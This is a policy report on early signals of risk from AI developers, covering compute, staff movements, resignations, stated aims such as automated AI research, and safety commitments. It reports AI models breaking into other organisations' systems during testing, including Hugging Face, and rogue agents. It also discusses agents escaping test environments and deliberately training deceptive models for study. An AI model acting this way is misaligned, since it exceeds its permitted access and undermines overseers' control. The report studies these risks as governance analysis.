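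Five developers are too few for a meaningful correlation, but a watch list of the three largest users of compute, made in December 2025, would have included both of the eventual leaders.

### How capability outruns visible compute

Toner and Fist argued in 2023 that compute was strongly correlated with capability "for a given type of AI model", but warned that thresholds based on it would not be enough on their own for long. The types have since changed, and many models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which uses compute for every question. A developer can get better answers from a finished model by letting it work for longer, and the training total doesn't include that compute. Caputo doubts that the European law's phrase about compute "used for training" covers it. When Mertens and colleagues added back ten reasoning models they had left out of their main analysis,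 progress at the top depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor.

Reinforcement learning has changed what a given amount of training compute can achieve. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. Epoch AI estimates that new methods for training reasoning models then let developers match earlier performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training matches an older one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 at coding and search, though it probably used less training compute.

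The size of GPT-5's final training run would have led forecasters to expect a weaker model. OpenAI's whole research budget would have been a better guide, since it was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. This helps outsiders, because contracts and funding rounds reveal more about the budget than about any one run. It is also an argument for tying rules to the developer.

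Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result even without a change of approach. Mertens and colleagues estimate that advances shared across the field made compute 7.5 times more effective between their first period, which ended in September 2023, and their last, which began in July 2024. A result that took 10^25 FLOP in the first period would have taken about 1.3 × 10^24 in the last, far below the European threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimates somewhat faster gains than earlier work found. The savings are larger at modest levels of ability, where the least compute any major developer used to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell about 50-fold.

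#### Borrowing from stronger models

A developer can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method loosely called distillation. The stronger model's developer has already paid for most of the compute. DeepSeek, for example, reported direct costs of less than $6 million for a model that had learned partly from another DeepSeek model. Casper and colleagues point out that this figure leaves out the other model's cost.

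The amount of text required is small. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts it at about 4 billion tokens in one well-known case. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, and Epoch AI thinks these may have supplied up to 100 billion tokens. An outsider following MiniMax's chip contracts would have seen no sign of any such collection.

Distillation preserves less of the teacher's ability as the student model shrinks. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing scores 25%, the teacher in that case scored 71.5%. A student with 32 billion weights scored 62%, one with 7 billion scored 49%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%. Students can also do better on the tests their developers had in mind than on other tasks. Epoch AI's guess, which it calls weak, is that distillation reduces the compute needed for broadly similar abilities by several times,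 which is not enough to close a tenfold gap. The saving can be much larger for a single narrow skill, which is more worrying if that skill is dangerous.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) lists four techniques that could keep a capable model under a legal threshold: distillation, extensive fine-tuning, enlarging an existing model, and using a lot of compute when the model answers. Toner and Fist had already anticipated the incentive to stay under a threshold. They compared it to the effect of the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large payments into small ones.

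#### Chips in other people's buildings

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, and MiniMax rents all of its research compute. A data center's owner may even compete with the company using it. xAI built Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, for its own models, but in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of it. Continuing to count those chips as xAI's would overstate the compute available to xAI and understate Anthropic's.

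Developers can also rent compute across borders. Epoch AI expects that Chinese developers could rent additional chips through the cloud, so a count of the chips inside China would understate what they can train. A young company anywhere could also rent from a foreign provider, and if neither side announced the deal, no one else would know about it.

#### Chips that serve customers

The errors described so far all make a developer look weaker than it is, but counting the chips it uses to serve customers makes it look stronger. OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and serving users, so perhaps 900,000 of the 1.7 million H100 equivalents it had at the end of that year were available for research.

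A developer without customers can put nearly all its compute into research. With 450,000 chips, it would have about a quarter of OpenAI's total compute but half of OpenAI's research compute. A reviewer who ranked companies by total chips would therefore place a company like SSI too low. Epoch AI's published breakdowns all cover companies that sell something, so outsiders can't tell how a company without products divides its compute. Such a company might use almost all of it for experiments and train no large model for years.

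A developer that has released nothing has to pay for everything with investors' money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how even the largest developers now plan infrastructure that costs far more than their profits, so needing outside money is not very unusual. Because such plans depend on raising that money, an announced plan is weaker evidence of future capability than chips already in use.

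### Which dangers, and how much care

Few studies have directly tested how dangerous capabilities change with scale. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that, in two families of open models, dangerous capability tended to rise with model size once safeguards were removed. They compared sizes within each family, so their results are of little help in comparing two developers that use different methods.

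Indirect evidence also suggests that more compute raises the chance of most abilities, including harmful ones. Epoch AI examined 15 tests and found a typical correlation of 0.79 between scores on two tests in the same field and 0.68 between tests in different fields, so a model that is good at one thing is usually good at others. Epoch AI also reports that general ability is strongly correlated with training compute and release date. The correlations are probably inflated, though, because models released years apart differ on almost any test.

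Compute is a weaker guide to any one ability than to overall capability. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on competition mathematics, the 41-fold spread in efficiency within developers grew to 186-fold, possibly because some developers had focused on mathematics. A developer could likewise focus on biology or computer security. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests and found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. An observer could have predicted a stronger model from Anthropic's chip contracts, but could hardly have predicted that it would stand out at writing exploits.

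Developers with far less compute can also reach a dangerous ability not long after the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. By October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the cybersecurity ability that the best closed models had shown six or seven months earlier, and anyone could download it. A regulator could have used compute to predict quite well which developers would reach that ability first, but a rule that covered only the largest spenders would have given the regulator about half a year before a developer outside the rule reached it too.

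Some harms need hardly any compute. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) used data on more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. It also estimated the computing power needed for campaigns of disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and sexual extortion, and found that ordinary consumer hardware could run nearly all of them. Puri assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion weights are good enough for these campaigns, which he admits isn't fully proven. However, one experiment he cites found that a model with 7 billion weights was as politically persuasive as many larger ones. Lowering the legal thresholds wouldn't help much, because the common business and academic tasks he measured need more compute than the campaigns do.

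*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) documents continuing disagreement among researchers about whether compute is a good enough proxy for risk to use in law. Some support well-designed thresholds, some want them only in combination with measures closer to the actual risk, and others would avoid them. An early reviewer has a stronger case for relying on compute than a regulator with a finished model to test, because alternatives such as test results and user numbers don't exist yet. A large contract is a good reason to start asking questions, and the reviewer has some time to ask them because chips often take a few months to go from sale to operation.

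Compute contracts and spending don't show whether a developer's practices are unsafe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models broke into other organisations' systems during testing, are three of the five largest users of compute on Epoch AI's list. That doesn't show that large developers are careless, because they run far more tests than small ones and may disclose more of what goes wrong. Anthropic's misunderstanding with its testing partner could have happened to a developer with any amount of compute.

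## Hiring, team composition and departures

A developer's staff may be a better guide to how carefully it works than its chip contracts, which reveal almost nothing about this. Outsiders can often find out who has joined, who has left and which jobs the company is advertising. New recruits and job adverts are mainly evidence of what the developer will be able to build, while departures may also show how it behaves.

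### Who joins

Much of the skill of training a large model is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and seldom write down. An experienced engineer may notice early that a run is failing, or remember which mixtures of training data gave poor results. Engineers take this knowledge with them when they change jobs, so a start-up that hires people who have trained a leading model can avoid some expensive mistakes.

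*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) traces how staff move between AI developers. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab with several people who had led the later stages of training for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Fletcher and Khan think their knowledge could speed up the new company's work. But in January 2026, after about 15 months, three of the group returned to OpenAI together. A reviewer who still relied on the list of founding staff would have overrated the start-up.

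Recruits don't always repeat their earlier work. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, had reinforcement learning experience from Google DeepMind, but Fletcher and Khan judge that xAI never applied that experience systematically. Their study describes where people went but does not test whether those moves predict what later models can do.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, tested a prediction of company value. They searched a database of about 535 million employment records for jobs whose titles or descriptions contained any of 213 AI terms, and mapped workers' moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They gave each company a score, which was higher if it recruited from companies that were themselves central to the network.

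Across 3,329 companies, a rise of one standard deviation in this score was associated with a 2.3% higher company value the following year, after adjusting for staff numbers, assets and cash. The score alone explained only about 0.4% of the variation in value within companies over time. Companies whose position had suddenly improved were worth about 10% more on average over the following years than similar companies whose position had not, but their earnings did not clearly rise.

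A higher value is weak evidence of a more capable model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that good prospects could attract both workers and investors. The problem is worse for AI start-ups because, as Leonis Capital observed, investors price them partly by who has joined. Li and colleagues' study also leaves out private developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and it stops in 2022 partly because records of later moves are less complete. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) follows about 1.2 million AI workers in the United States, but it is about productivity. Neither study tests whether experienced recruits make a dangerous capability more likely.

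### What job adverts reveal

Hiring a specialist takes money and a lot of management time, so a company will usually hire one only for work it means to do. A job advert can therefore reveal a plan months before there is a result, though the same advert often has more than one plausible explanation.

| Role advertised | What the developer may be planning | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineer | To protect valuable model weights | It needs ordinary protection for its office systems |
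| Model evaluator | To test a model of its own soon | It wants to compare other companies' models |
| Biologist | To check whether a model could help make a weapon | It is building a model for drug discovery |
| Reinforcement learning researcher | To train a model that reasons or acts by itself | It is running small experiments on an existing model |

Biologists are the hardest hires to interpret. A developer might hire them to find a dangerous capability, to do work that creates one, or both.

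Advertising a job costs much less than hiring someone, so a company can leave an advert up for a job it isn't trying to fill, or advertise safety jobs because doing so looks good. It can also recruit through friends and never advertise the jobs that matter most.

Li and colleagues cite earlier research that found more demand for AI skills at companies with higher market values, more cash and more research spending. Some of what a reviewer learns from job adverts may therefore already be known from a funding round. That research examined which companies want AI workers, not whether their adverts predict a later model's abilities.

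Xu, Mariani and colleagues (2021) tested another early signal, patents, in *Citations or dollars?*. Across 7,440 companies, the economic value of a company's early patents accurately predicted its later research success. A smaller group of future top performers had no such patents, but the technological value of their early patents identified them. This is encouraging for early judgment in general, but it may not apply to job adverts, which describe work a company hopes somebody will do rather than something it has already invented.

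### Counting safety staff

The share of staff who work on safety, an apparently simple measure of a developer's priorities, depends on which jobs the reviewer counts as safety work. Suppose a company of 1,000 people has 30 studying long-term risks from AI, 70 building filters against misuse and 100 working on security. Its safety share is 3% if the reviewer counts only the first group, 10% if the reviewer counts the first two and 20% if the reviewer counts all three.

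Outsiders may not know whether a safety team exists. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its research leaders for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement reported to its head of safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Both accounts could be largely true if the same people were doing the same work under different managers.

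Earlier changes are clearer. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people, in May 2024, and its AGI Readiness team that October. It disbanded a third team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026, as The Next Web also reported. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that resignations had decimated the group working on the dangers of very advanced AI. Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left, besides the two heads of the Superalignment team. This list isn't enough to calculate a staffing share, because it omits new recruits and the people who stayed.

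None of these reports tests whether developers with fewer safety staff later have more incidents. Outsiders can easily make only one comparison, and it is discouraging. Fletcher and Khan describe a pattern of safety researchers moving from OpenAI to Anthropic, yet in 2026 models from both companies broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic may still have had fewer failures per test, and two companies are far too few to show whether safety staffing predicts incidents.

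### Two resignations in 2026

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had grasped it but were caught in a race. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake.

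Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. But he feared that it would have to cut corners later. His resignation therefore reflected what he expected Anthropic to do more than anything he had witnessed.

Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone, and put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10%. But he considered the risk from current models low and believed Anthropic was trying its best.

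Coxon resigned after the most obvious warning signs were public. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that both companies had disclosed their models' break-ins that summer and paused some evaluations. After Coxon left, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for more cautious development, and AI company leaders signed a non-binding safety pledge with President Trump. *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»* (Сизов, 2026) describes both as part of the debate that followed. The website incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October fit Coxon's general warning, but he had not predicted those specific incidents.

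David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay published on 3 October 2026, he called the company's culture "broken". He argued that OpenAI worked by trial and error, looking for problems and improving its safeguards afterwards, and that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). Robinson wanted developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection. OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices.

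Robinson's complaint is more useful to a reviewer than Coxon's because outsiders can check part of it. OpenAI's handling of its internal mathematics model fits his description, since the company wrote new tests only after staff saw unwanted behaviour. He too was describing problems that had already appeared. In the weeks before his essay, OpenAI paused its training, cancelled a model over safety problems and notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

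In November, OpenAI announced training rules and outside assessments that are steps towards the layers of protection Robinson wanted. But the company had been changing its rules before he left, so his resignation may have made little difference.

Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in May 2024 is old enough to compare with later events. Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. Two years later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Leike had given no date and no particular kind of failure, so almost any later incident would have seemed to confirm his warning. Models from Anthropic, which he had since joined, also broke into outside systems.

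### How much a resignation should count

People who leave a developer, and especially those who then publish an essay, are not representative of its staff and are likely to be unhappier than their colleagues. Coxon's case is somewhat stronger because Hubinger and another current Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, agreed with much of what he had written. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading developers had also signed a letter calling for ways to slow automated AI development, but they too were self-selected, and their letter was about the whole industry.

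Coxon also gave up money by leaving two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he kept shares in OpenAI. The sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but he could still be wrong about the risk.

Many departures have ordinary causes. John Schulman and Lilian Weng, who had both worked on safety at OpenAI, later joined Thinking Machines Lab. A new company can offer more interesting work as well as more money. Fletcher and Khan estimate that the founders of Thinking Machines Lab had stayed at OpenAI for about three to four years, so Robinson's three and a half years were not unusually short. When senior executives left OpenAI in August 2026, one source called it an overdue clearing out of poor performers, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Some departures are involuntary. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed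 three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

Confidentiality can also lead a reviewer to underestimate the risk, because people with serious concerns may leave quietly. In 2024, OpenAI's exit terms put departing staff at risk of losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. A reviewer who hears no criticism can't tell whether staff are content or afraid to speak.

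Confidentiality terms can affect how much a reviewer learns from a public resignation over safety. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of developers are harmful, and that in a given year somebody publicly resigns over safety at 60% of the harmful developers and 30% of the harmless ones. A resignation then raises the chance that a developer is harmful from 10% to about 18%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 6%. But if harmful developers use stricter confidentiality terms that halve their rate to 30%, a resignation is equally likely at either kind of developer and the reviewer learns nothing from it.

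Nobody knows how often departures from AI developers are followed by incidents. To estimate this, researchers would need a list of departures from many developers, including people who left quietly, and a record of later incidents that didn't depend on what each company chose to disclose. The well-known departures of Coxon, Robinson and Leike were from two companies, and people remember them partly because of what the three wrote.

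A resignation is most useful when the departing employee makes a claim that somebody can check, such as that the developer skipped a test or ignored an objection. A regulator could then ask for the relevant records. It would learn much less from the employee's estimate of the chance of human extinction, which may be the same for every developer.

### Twenty researchers and no safety department

A developer might have 20 elite researchers and no safety department, with founders who say that everyone works on safety, much as SSI has presented itself. The researchers' experience would be a fairly strong sign that the company could train a capable model if it got enough compute. Its job adverts would probably add little evidence, since a team that small can hire people its members already know.

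If a developer had no separate safety department, the share of its staff counted as working on safety would be either 0% or 100%. A serious argument for this structure is that a separate department can be sidelined, and OpenAI has repeatedly closed or reorganised its safety teams. OpenAI makes a similar argument about ethics, which it says does not belong to one owner or team, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026).

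Some safety work needs a named person to do it. Without one, the company could have a misunderstanding like the one between Anthropic and its testing partner, because twenty people who care about safety could each assume that somebody else had checked that a test machine was offline. If the researchers who want a training run to continue also decide whether it is safe, the company lacks the independent layer of protection that Robinson recommended.

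Departures would help little in judging the risk because the team is so small. Suppose each employee of an ordinary developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of resigning with a public warning. A company of 5,000 would then have at least one such resignation in more than 99% of years, but the team of 20 would have one in only 2%. Even if the small company were so badly run that its staff were ten times as likely to resign this way, it would still have no such resignation in about 82% of years.

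A reviewer would have to ask the company directly who can stop a training run, who checks that a test machine is offline, and how many hours people spent on such work last month. If everyone really does work on safety, 20 people should be able to answer within a day.

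## Stated research aims

A stated research aim is a developer's own account of what it intends to make or discover. Even a small, secretive developer has to tell investors and recruits something about its aims. An aim may be a broad goal without a deadline, such as superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or the automation of AI research, or a plan with a date, such as a working system by next September. A developer may also propose to create a hazard in order to study it. For example, a safety team might train a model to deceive people to test ways of detecting deception.

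It is hard to hold a company to a broad goal because nobody can show that it has failed, whereas the public can see when a dated plan fails. A proposal to create a hazard is more useful to a reviewer than either, because the developer has already named the dangerous thing it expects to make.

### When a statement is informative

Richard Socher, chief executive of the start-up Recursive, wants to build a "Eureka machine" that would eventually make nearly all of humanity's future inventions. In *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) called this goal his version of going to Mars. A company could easily use a slogan like this whether or not it had any such plan.

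A developer's stated aim is evidence of what it will do only if developers who mean it state it more often than those who don't. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new AI companies will seriously try to automate AI research, and that 18 of those 20 say they will. Suppose also that 36 of the other 80 make the same claim because investors like the idea. Then 18 of the 54 companies making the claim mean it, so hearing it raises the chance that a company is serious from 20% to 33%.

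An insincere company can make the claim as easily as a sincere one. A costly signal is one that an insincere company would find too expensive to send. If 9 of the 18 serious companies then sign a large chip contract for automated research, and only 2 of the 36 others do, a company with both the claim and the contract has an 82% chance of being serious, up from 33% based on the claim alone. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it is useful to look at what a company has spent as well as what it has announced.

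A stated aim is slightly stronger evidence that a developer means to try if it includes a date, because missing the date is embarrassing when the target was precise enough for outsiders to notice. The evidence is much stronger if the developer commits staff and chips that it could have used for something else. Even then, the developer may still fail.

### Companies founded to automate AI research

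Several companies founded in 2025 and 2026 are pursuing recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round.

Recursive is the most explicit about it. In January 2026, Socher told interviewers that he had started a company to close this loop but couldn't share much, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). He was raising money at the time, and by May the company had raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Startup Recursive Superintelligence Secures $650M* lists founders who had led research at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and Uber. The company had fewer than 30 employees and no product, but according to daily.dev's summary, it planned to launch a "Level 1" autonomous training system in mid-2026.

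Recursive published its first results on 11 June. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. The system set records on three tests, two in training language models and one in making code run faster on AI chips. The company seems to have carried out its plan on time, although an outsider would need a definition of "Level 1" to be sure.

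In July, Recursive agreed to buy $410 million of cloud computing from Amazon over several years. The sum is 63% of the $650 million it had raised, which makes it a much costlier signal than anything Socher told interviewers in January. Amazon's announcement (2026) does not give the length of the deal or how much Recursive must pay if it changes its plans. At the prices and efficiencies that Denain and Wu assume, $410 million spent on a single pretraining run would buy between 7 × 10^25 and 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, but Recursive is more likely to spread the money over many small experiments.

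Mirendil's aim is less clear. While its two founders, both formerly of Anthropic, were still negotiating with investors, The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research* reported that they wanted to advance fields such as biology and materials science. By June 2026 they had raised $200 million. In *Mirendil*, written for the investor Kleiner Perkins, Hamid (2026) described the goal as AI that accelerates its own research. *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026) likewise described a plan to sell self-improving AI.

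The accounts are compatible, because a system that improves itself could later work on biology, but a reviewer who had only the early account would have worried mainly about biological weapons. The founders' careers were a better clue. One founder, Harsh Mehta, had helped start Anthropic's effort to automate parts of its own research, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mirendil raises $200M to speed up scientific research with AI* (2026).

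Discovery Loop describes itself more mildly. Jeff Dean, long one of Google's leading engineers, founded it with three colleagues in August 2026 to build AI that can solve problems in machine learning, science and engineering. By 2 December it had raised $1.2 billion and hired 43 people. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) reports more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which agents work on the company's models and infrastructure. Dean never uses the word "superintelligence", but his method closely resembles Recursive's.

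A reviewer could infer quite a lot about capability from these statements. All three companies have announced that their purpose is to develop an ability that many safety frameworks treat as dangerous. Recursive and Discovery Loop already let agents change the code that trains models, and both will probably want much more compute as the agents generate more experiments to run.

The statements are nearly useless for judging how carefully the companies work. Recursive promises on its website to prioritise safety throughout, while Dean's announcement does not mention safety. That difference might reflect different attitudes to risk or different preferences about what to include in an announcement.

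### Exaggeration and silence

Developers have good reasons to exaggerate to investors. Fortune (2025) noted that predictions that human-level AI is close help to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. It also reported that more than three-quarters of the researchers in one survey doubted that scaling up current methods would produce human-level AI. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype* lists inflated valuations and "AI washing", or overstating how much a product relies on AI, among the signs of a bubble. Investors can exaggerate too. Hamid wrote that models were already doing meaningful AI research ("Not assisting. Doing it") in a post about a company his firm had just invested in.

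An official review would push developers the other way. Suppose that announcing an aim to automate AI research triggers six months of questions. In the invented group of 100 companies, perhaps only 6 of the 20 serious ones would still announce it, along with 16 of the other 80. A company that announced the aim would then have only a 27% chance of being serious. The bigger loss is that a reviewer could learn little from silence. Before the review, a company that made no such claim had a 4% chance of being serious. Afterwards it would have an 18% chance, close to the 20% for a company picked at random.

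This is a case of gaming an indicator, which means changing what a reviewer measures without changing what the reviewer cares about. Companies can game any indicator that affects how officials treat them, but some are much harder to fake than others. A developer can rewrite its slogan in an afternoon and its job adverts in a week, but hiding a $410 million contract is harder because the supplier also has records of it.

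Reviewers can also compare what a company tells different audiences. Misleading investors can be fraud, so a document used to raise money is usually better evidence of a company's plans than its home page. If a developer promises investors self-improving AI and tells a regulator that it makes "productivity tools for engineers", the reviewer can start by asking why the two descriptions differ.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants to make disclosure mandatory. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* argues that the best evidence about automated AI research comes from internal use, which developers have an incentive to keep private. ARI's plan would require quarterly reports based on figures an auditor can check, such as the share of compute used for autonomous work. The developer's own estimates would only supplement those figures. No developer would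 face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone.

That would remove much of the reason to keep quiet. But the plan covers only developers that have started a training run of at least 10^26 FLOP and spent $100 million on training in the past year. A company that runs thousands of small experiments could automate a good deal of research without starting a run that large.

### How often stated plans come true

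The writer Benjamin Todd made the broadest recent check on AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He compared about 18 months of predictions with what had happened by October 2026, using projections from an article he had published in March 2025 and numerical forecasts from a panel he joined that August. The panel also recorded the views of AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events.

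| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

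Todd's forecasts for both tests were higher than most and still far too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts did somewhat better. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that anyone who had read their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have done pretty well.

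That rule is generous, since it allows an event to take three times as long as forecast, and Todd devised it after seeing the results. He was also grading his own work, though he is open about his misses. A more serious problem is that the forecasts were not independent. AI progress sped up after 2024, and that one change made nearly everyone's forecasts too slow on nearly everything. If progress had slowed instead, the company leaders' forecasts might have been the least accurate.

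Some forecasts in the same period were too high. Epoch AI found that forecasters had expected scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, to approach 90% in 2025, but the scores ended nearer 80%. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a prediction that the best score on another test, Humanity's Last Exam, would be 75% by the end of that year, but the actual figure was 37.2%.

The scoring rule matters as much as the choice of forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) holds predictions strictly to their deadlines, and only one of the five it had settled by September came true. It selects the "loudest" predictions, so its sample is not typical either.

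One of its misses is the March 2025 forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* judged that this was still untrue even of Anthropic's own code. Amodei disagreed, but as Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months* points out, he was by then describing only Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Under Todd's rule, he would have had until September 2026.

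#### OpenAI's research intern

All these forecasts concern what AI in general would do by some date, but a reviewer would rather know whether a particular developer does what it plans. OpenAI provided a good test in October 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a true AI researcher by March 2028. He called these goals the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). Altman did not promise to meet the dates, but it is expensive to commit the core of a research programme to such goals.

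On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at OpenAI's customer prices.

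Those figures measure how much the agents worked, which is a poor guide to how much they achieved. The success rate also rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This is consistent with the definition, since an intern works under direction, but it suggests that the agents needed a lot of direction, even on tasks shorter than those the definition includes. Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded itself.

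The objection is fair, but a reviewer who had taken Altman seriously in October 2025 would still have been right on the main point, because within a year AI agents were doing a substantial share of the work in OpenAI's research organisation. The reviewer could not have predicted the break-in at Hugging Face from the target. OpenAI paused some of the same training after the break-in, as Fortune (2026) reported alongside the announcement. For a large developer with this kind of record, a reviewer could reasonably treat a near-term plan as roughly right and possibly a year late. Recursive, Mirendil and Discovery Loop are too young to have such a record.

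### The same aim with a safety label

Suppose two developers want an AI system that can do AI research by itself. Developer A says its system will speed up science, while Developer B calls its system a safety researcher that will find ways to keep advanced AI under control. Both developers give agents access to their training code and thousands of chips, let them test changes to a model, and keep the changes that raise the model's score.

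Developer B has a serious argument that other companies will probably build more capable AI whatever B does, and that human researchers may be too slow to make it safe. OpenAI similarly argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. But a system that can do safety research can probably also do research on making models more powerful. If somebody stole B's system, or B's investors demanded a product, labelling it a safety system would not change what it could do. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

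Most of the risk therefore comes from the method. Whatever the experiment is for, the chance that agents will escape their test environment depends on how well the developer isolates and monitors them. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, a kind of test that developers run partly for safety. American reviewers of pathogen research likewise ask what an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce, and good intentions do not exempt it.

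The aim matters where it changes the method. If B bought an existing AI system and used it only to look for deception in other models, it would end up with a better detector at much smaller risk. If it needed a deceptive model to study, it could keep the model small and isolated and never release it. A reviewer can check these things without deciding whether B is sincere. The aim also matters when a company is too new to have a method to inspect. A start-up that announces automated AI research should get questions sooner than one that announces a translation app.

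Judging B less strictly because of its label would encourage A to adopt the same label. A company could also move work between its own projects. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the computing power assigned to such models fell by 59% in the following week, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI's researchers were complying with a safety rule, and a company trying to avoid one could presumably reassign its chips just as fast.

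A reviewer should therefore ask A and B the same questions. ARI suggests several, including whether people can step in before an agent's changes go into later work, what share of the agents' output anyone examines, and whether the pace leaves time to examine it properly. Discovery Loop's 5,000 loops in about three months come to roughly 55 a day, more than one for every member of staff. If each result took a few hours to check, the staff might keep up, but they would have little time for anything else.

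## Safety commitments and internal governance as signs of later conduct

When a reviewer asks who checks the agents' work, a developer will often point to a document, such as a safety framework or a whistleblower policy. These documents ought to be the best early evidence of unsafe practice because, unlike chip contracts and research aims, they bear directly on how the company will behave. But a company can write them before it has trained anything, and the promises in them may become harder to keep once it has a valuable model and a competitor close behind.

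### What a reviewer can look for

Five features can exist before a model does, though outsiders can rarely see much of a company's security.

| Feature | What it is meant to prevent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form and board powers | Investors or a chief executive pushing through a dangerous project | The directors lose a fight with the chief executive |
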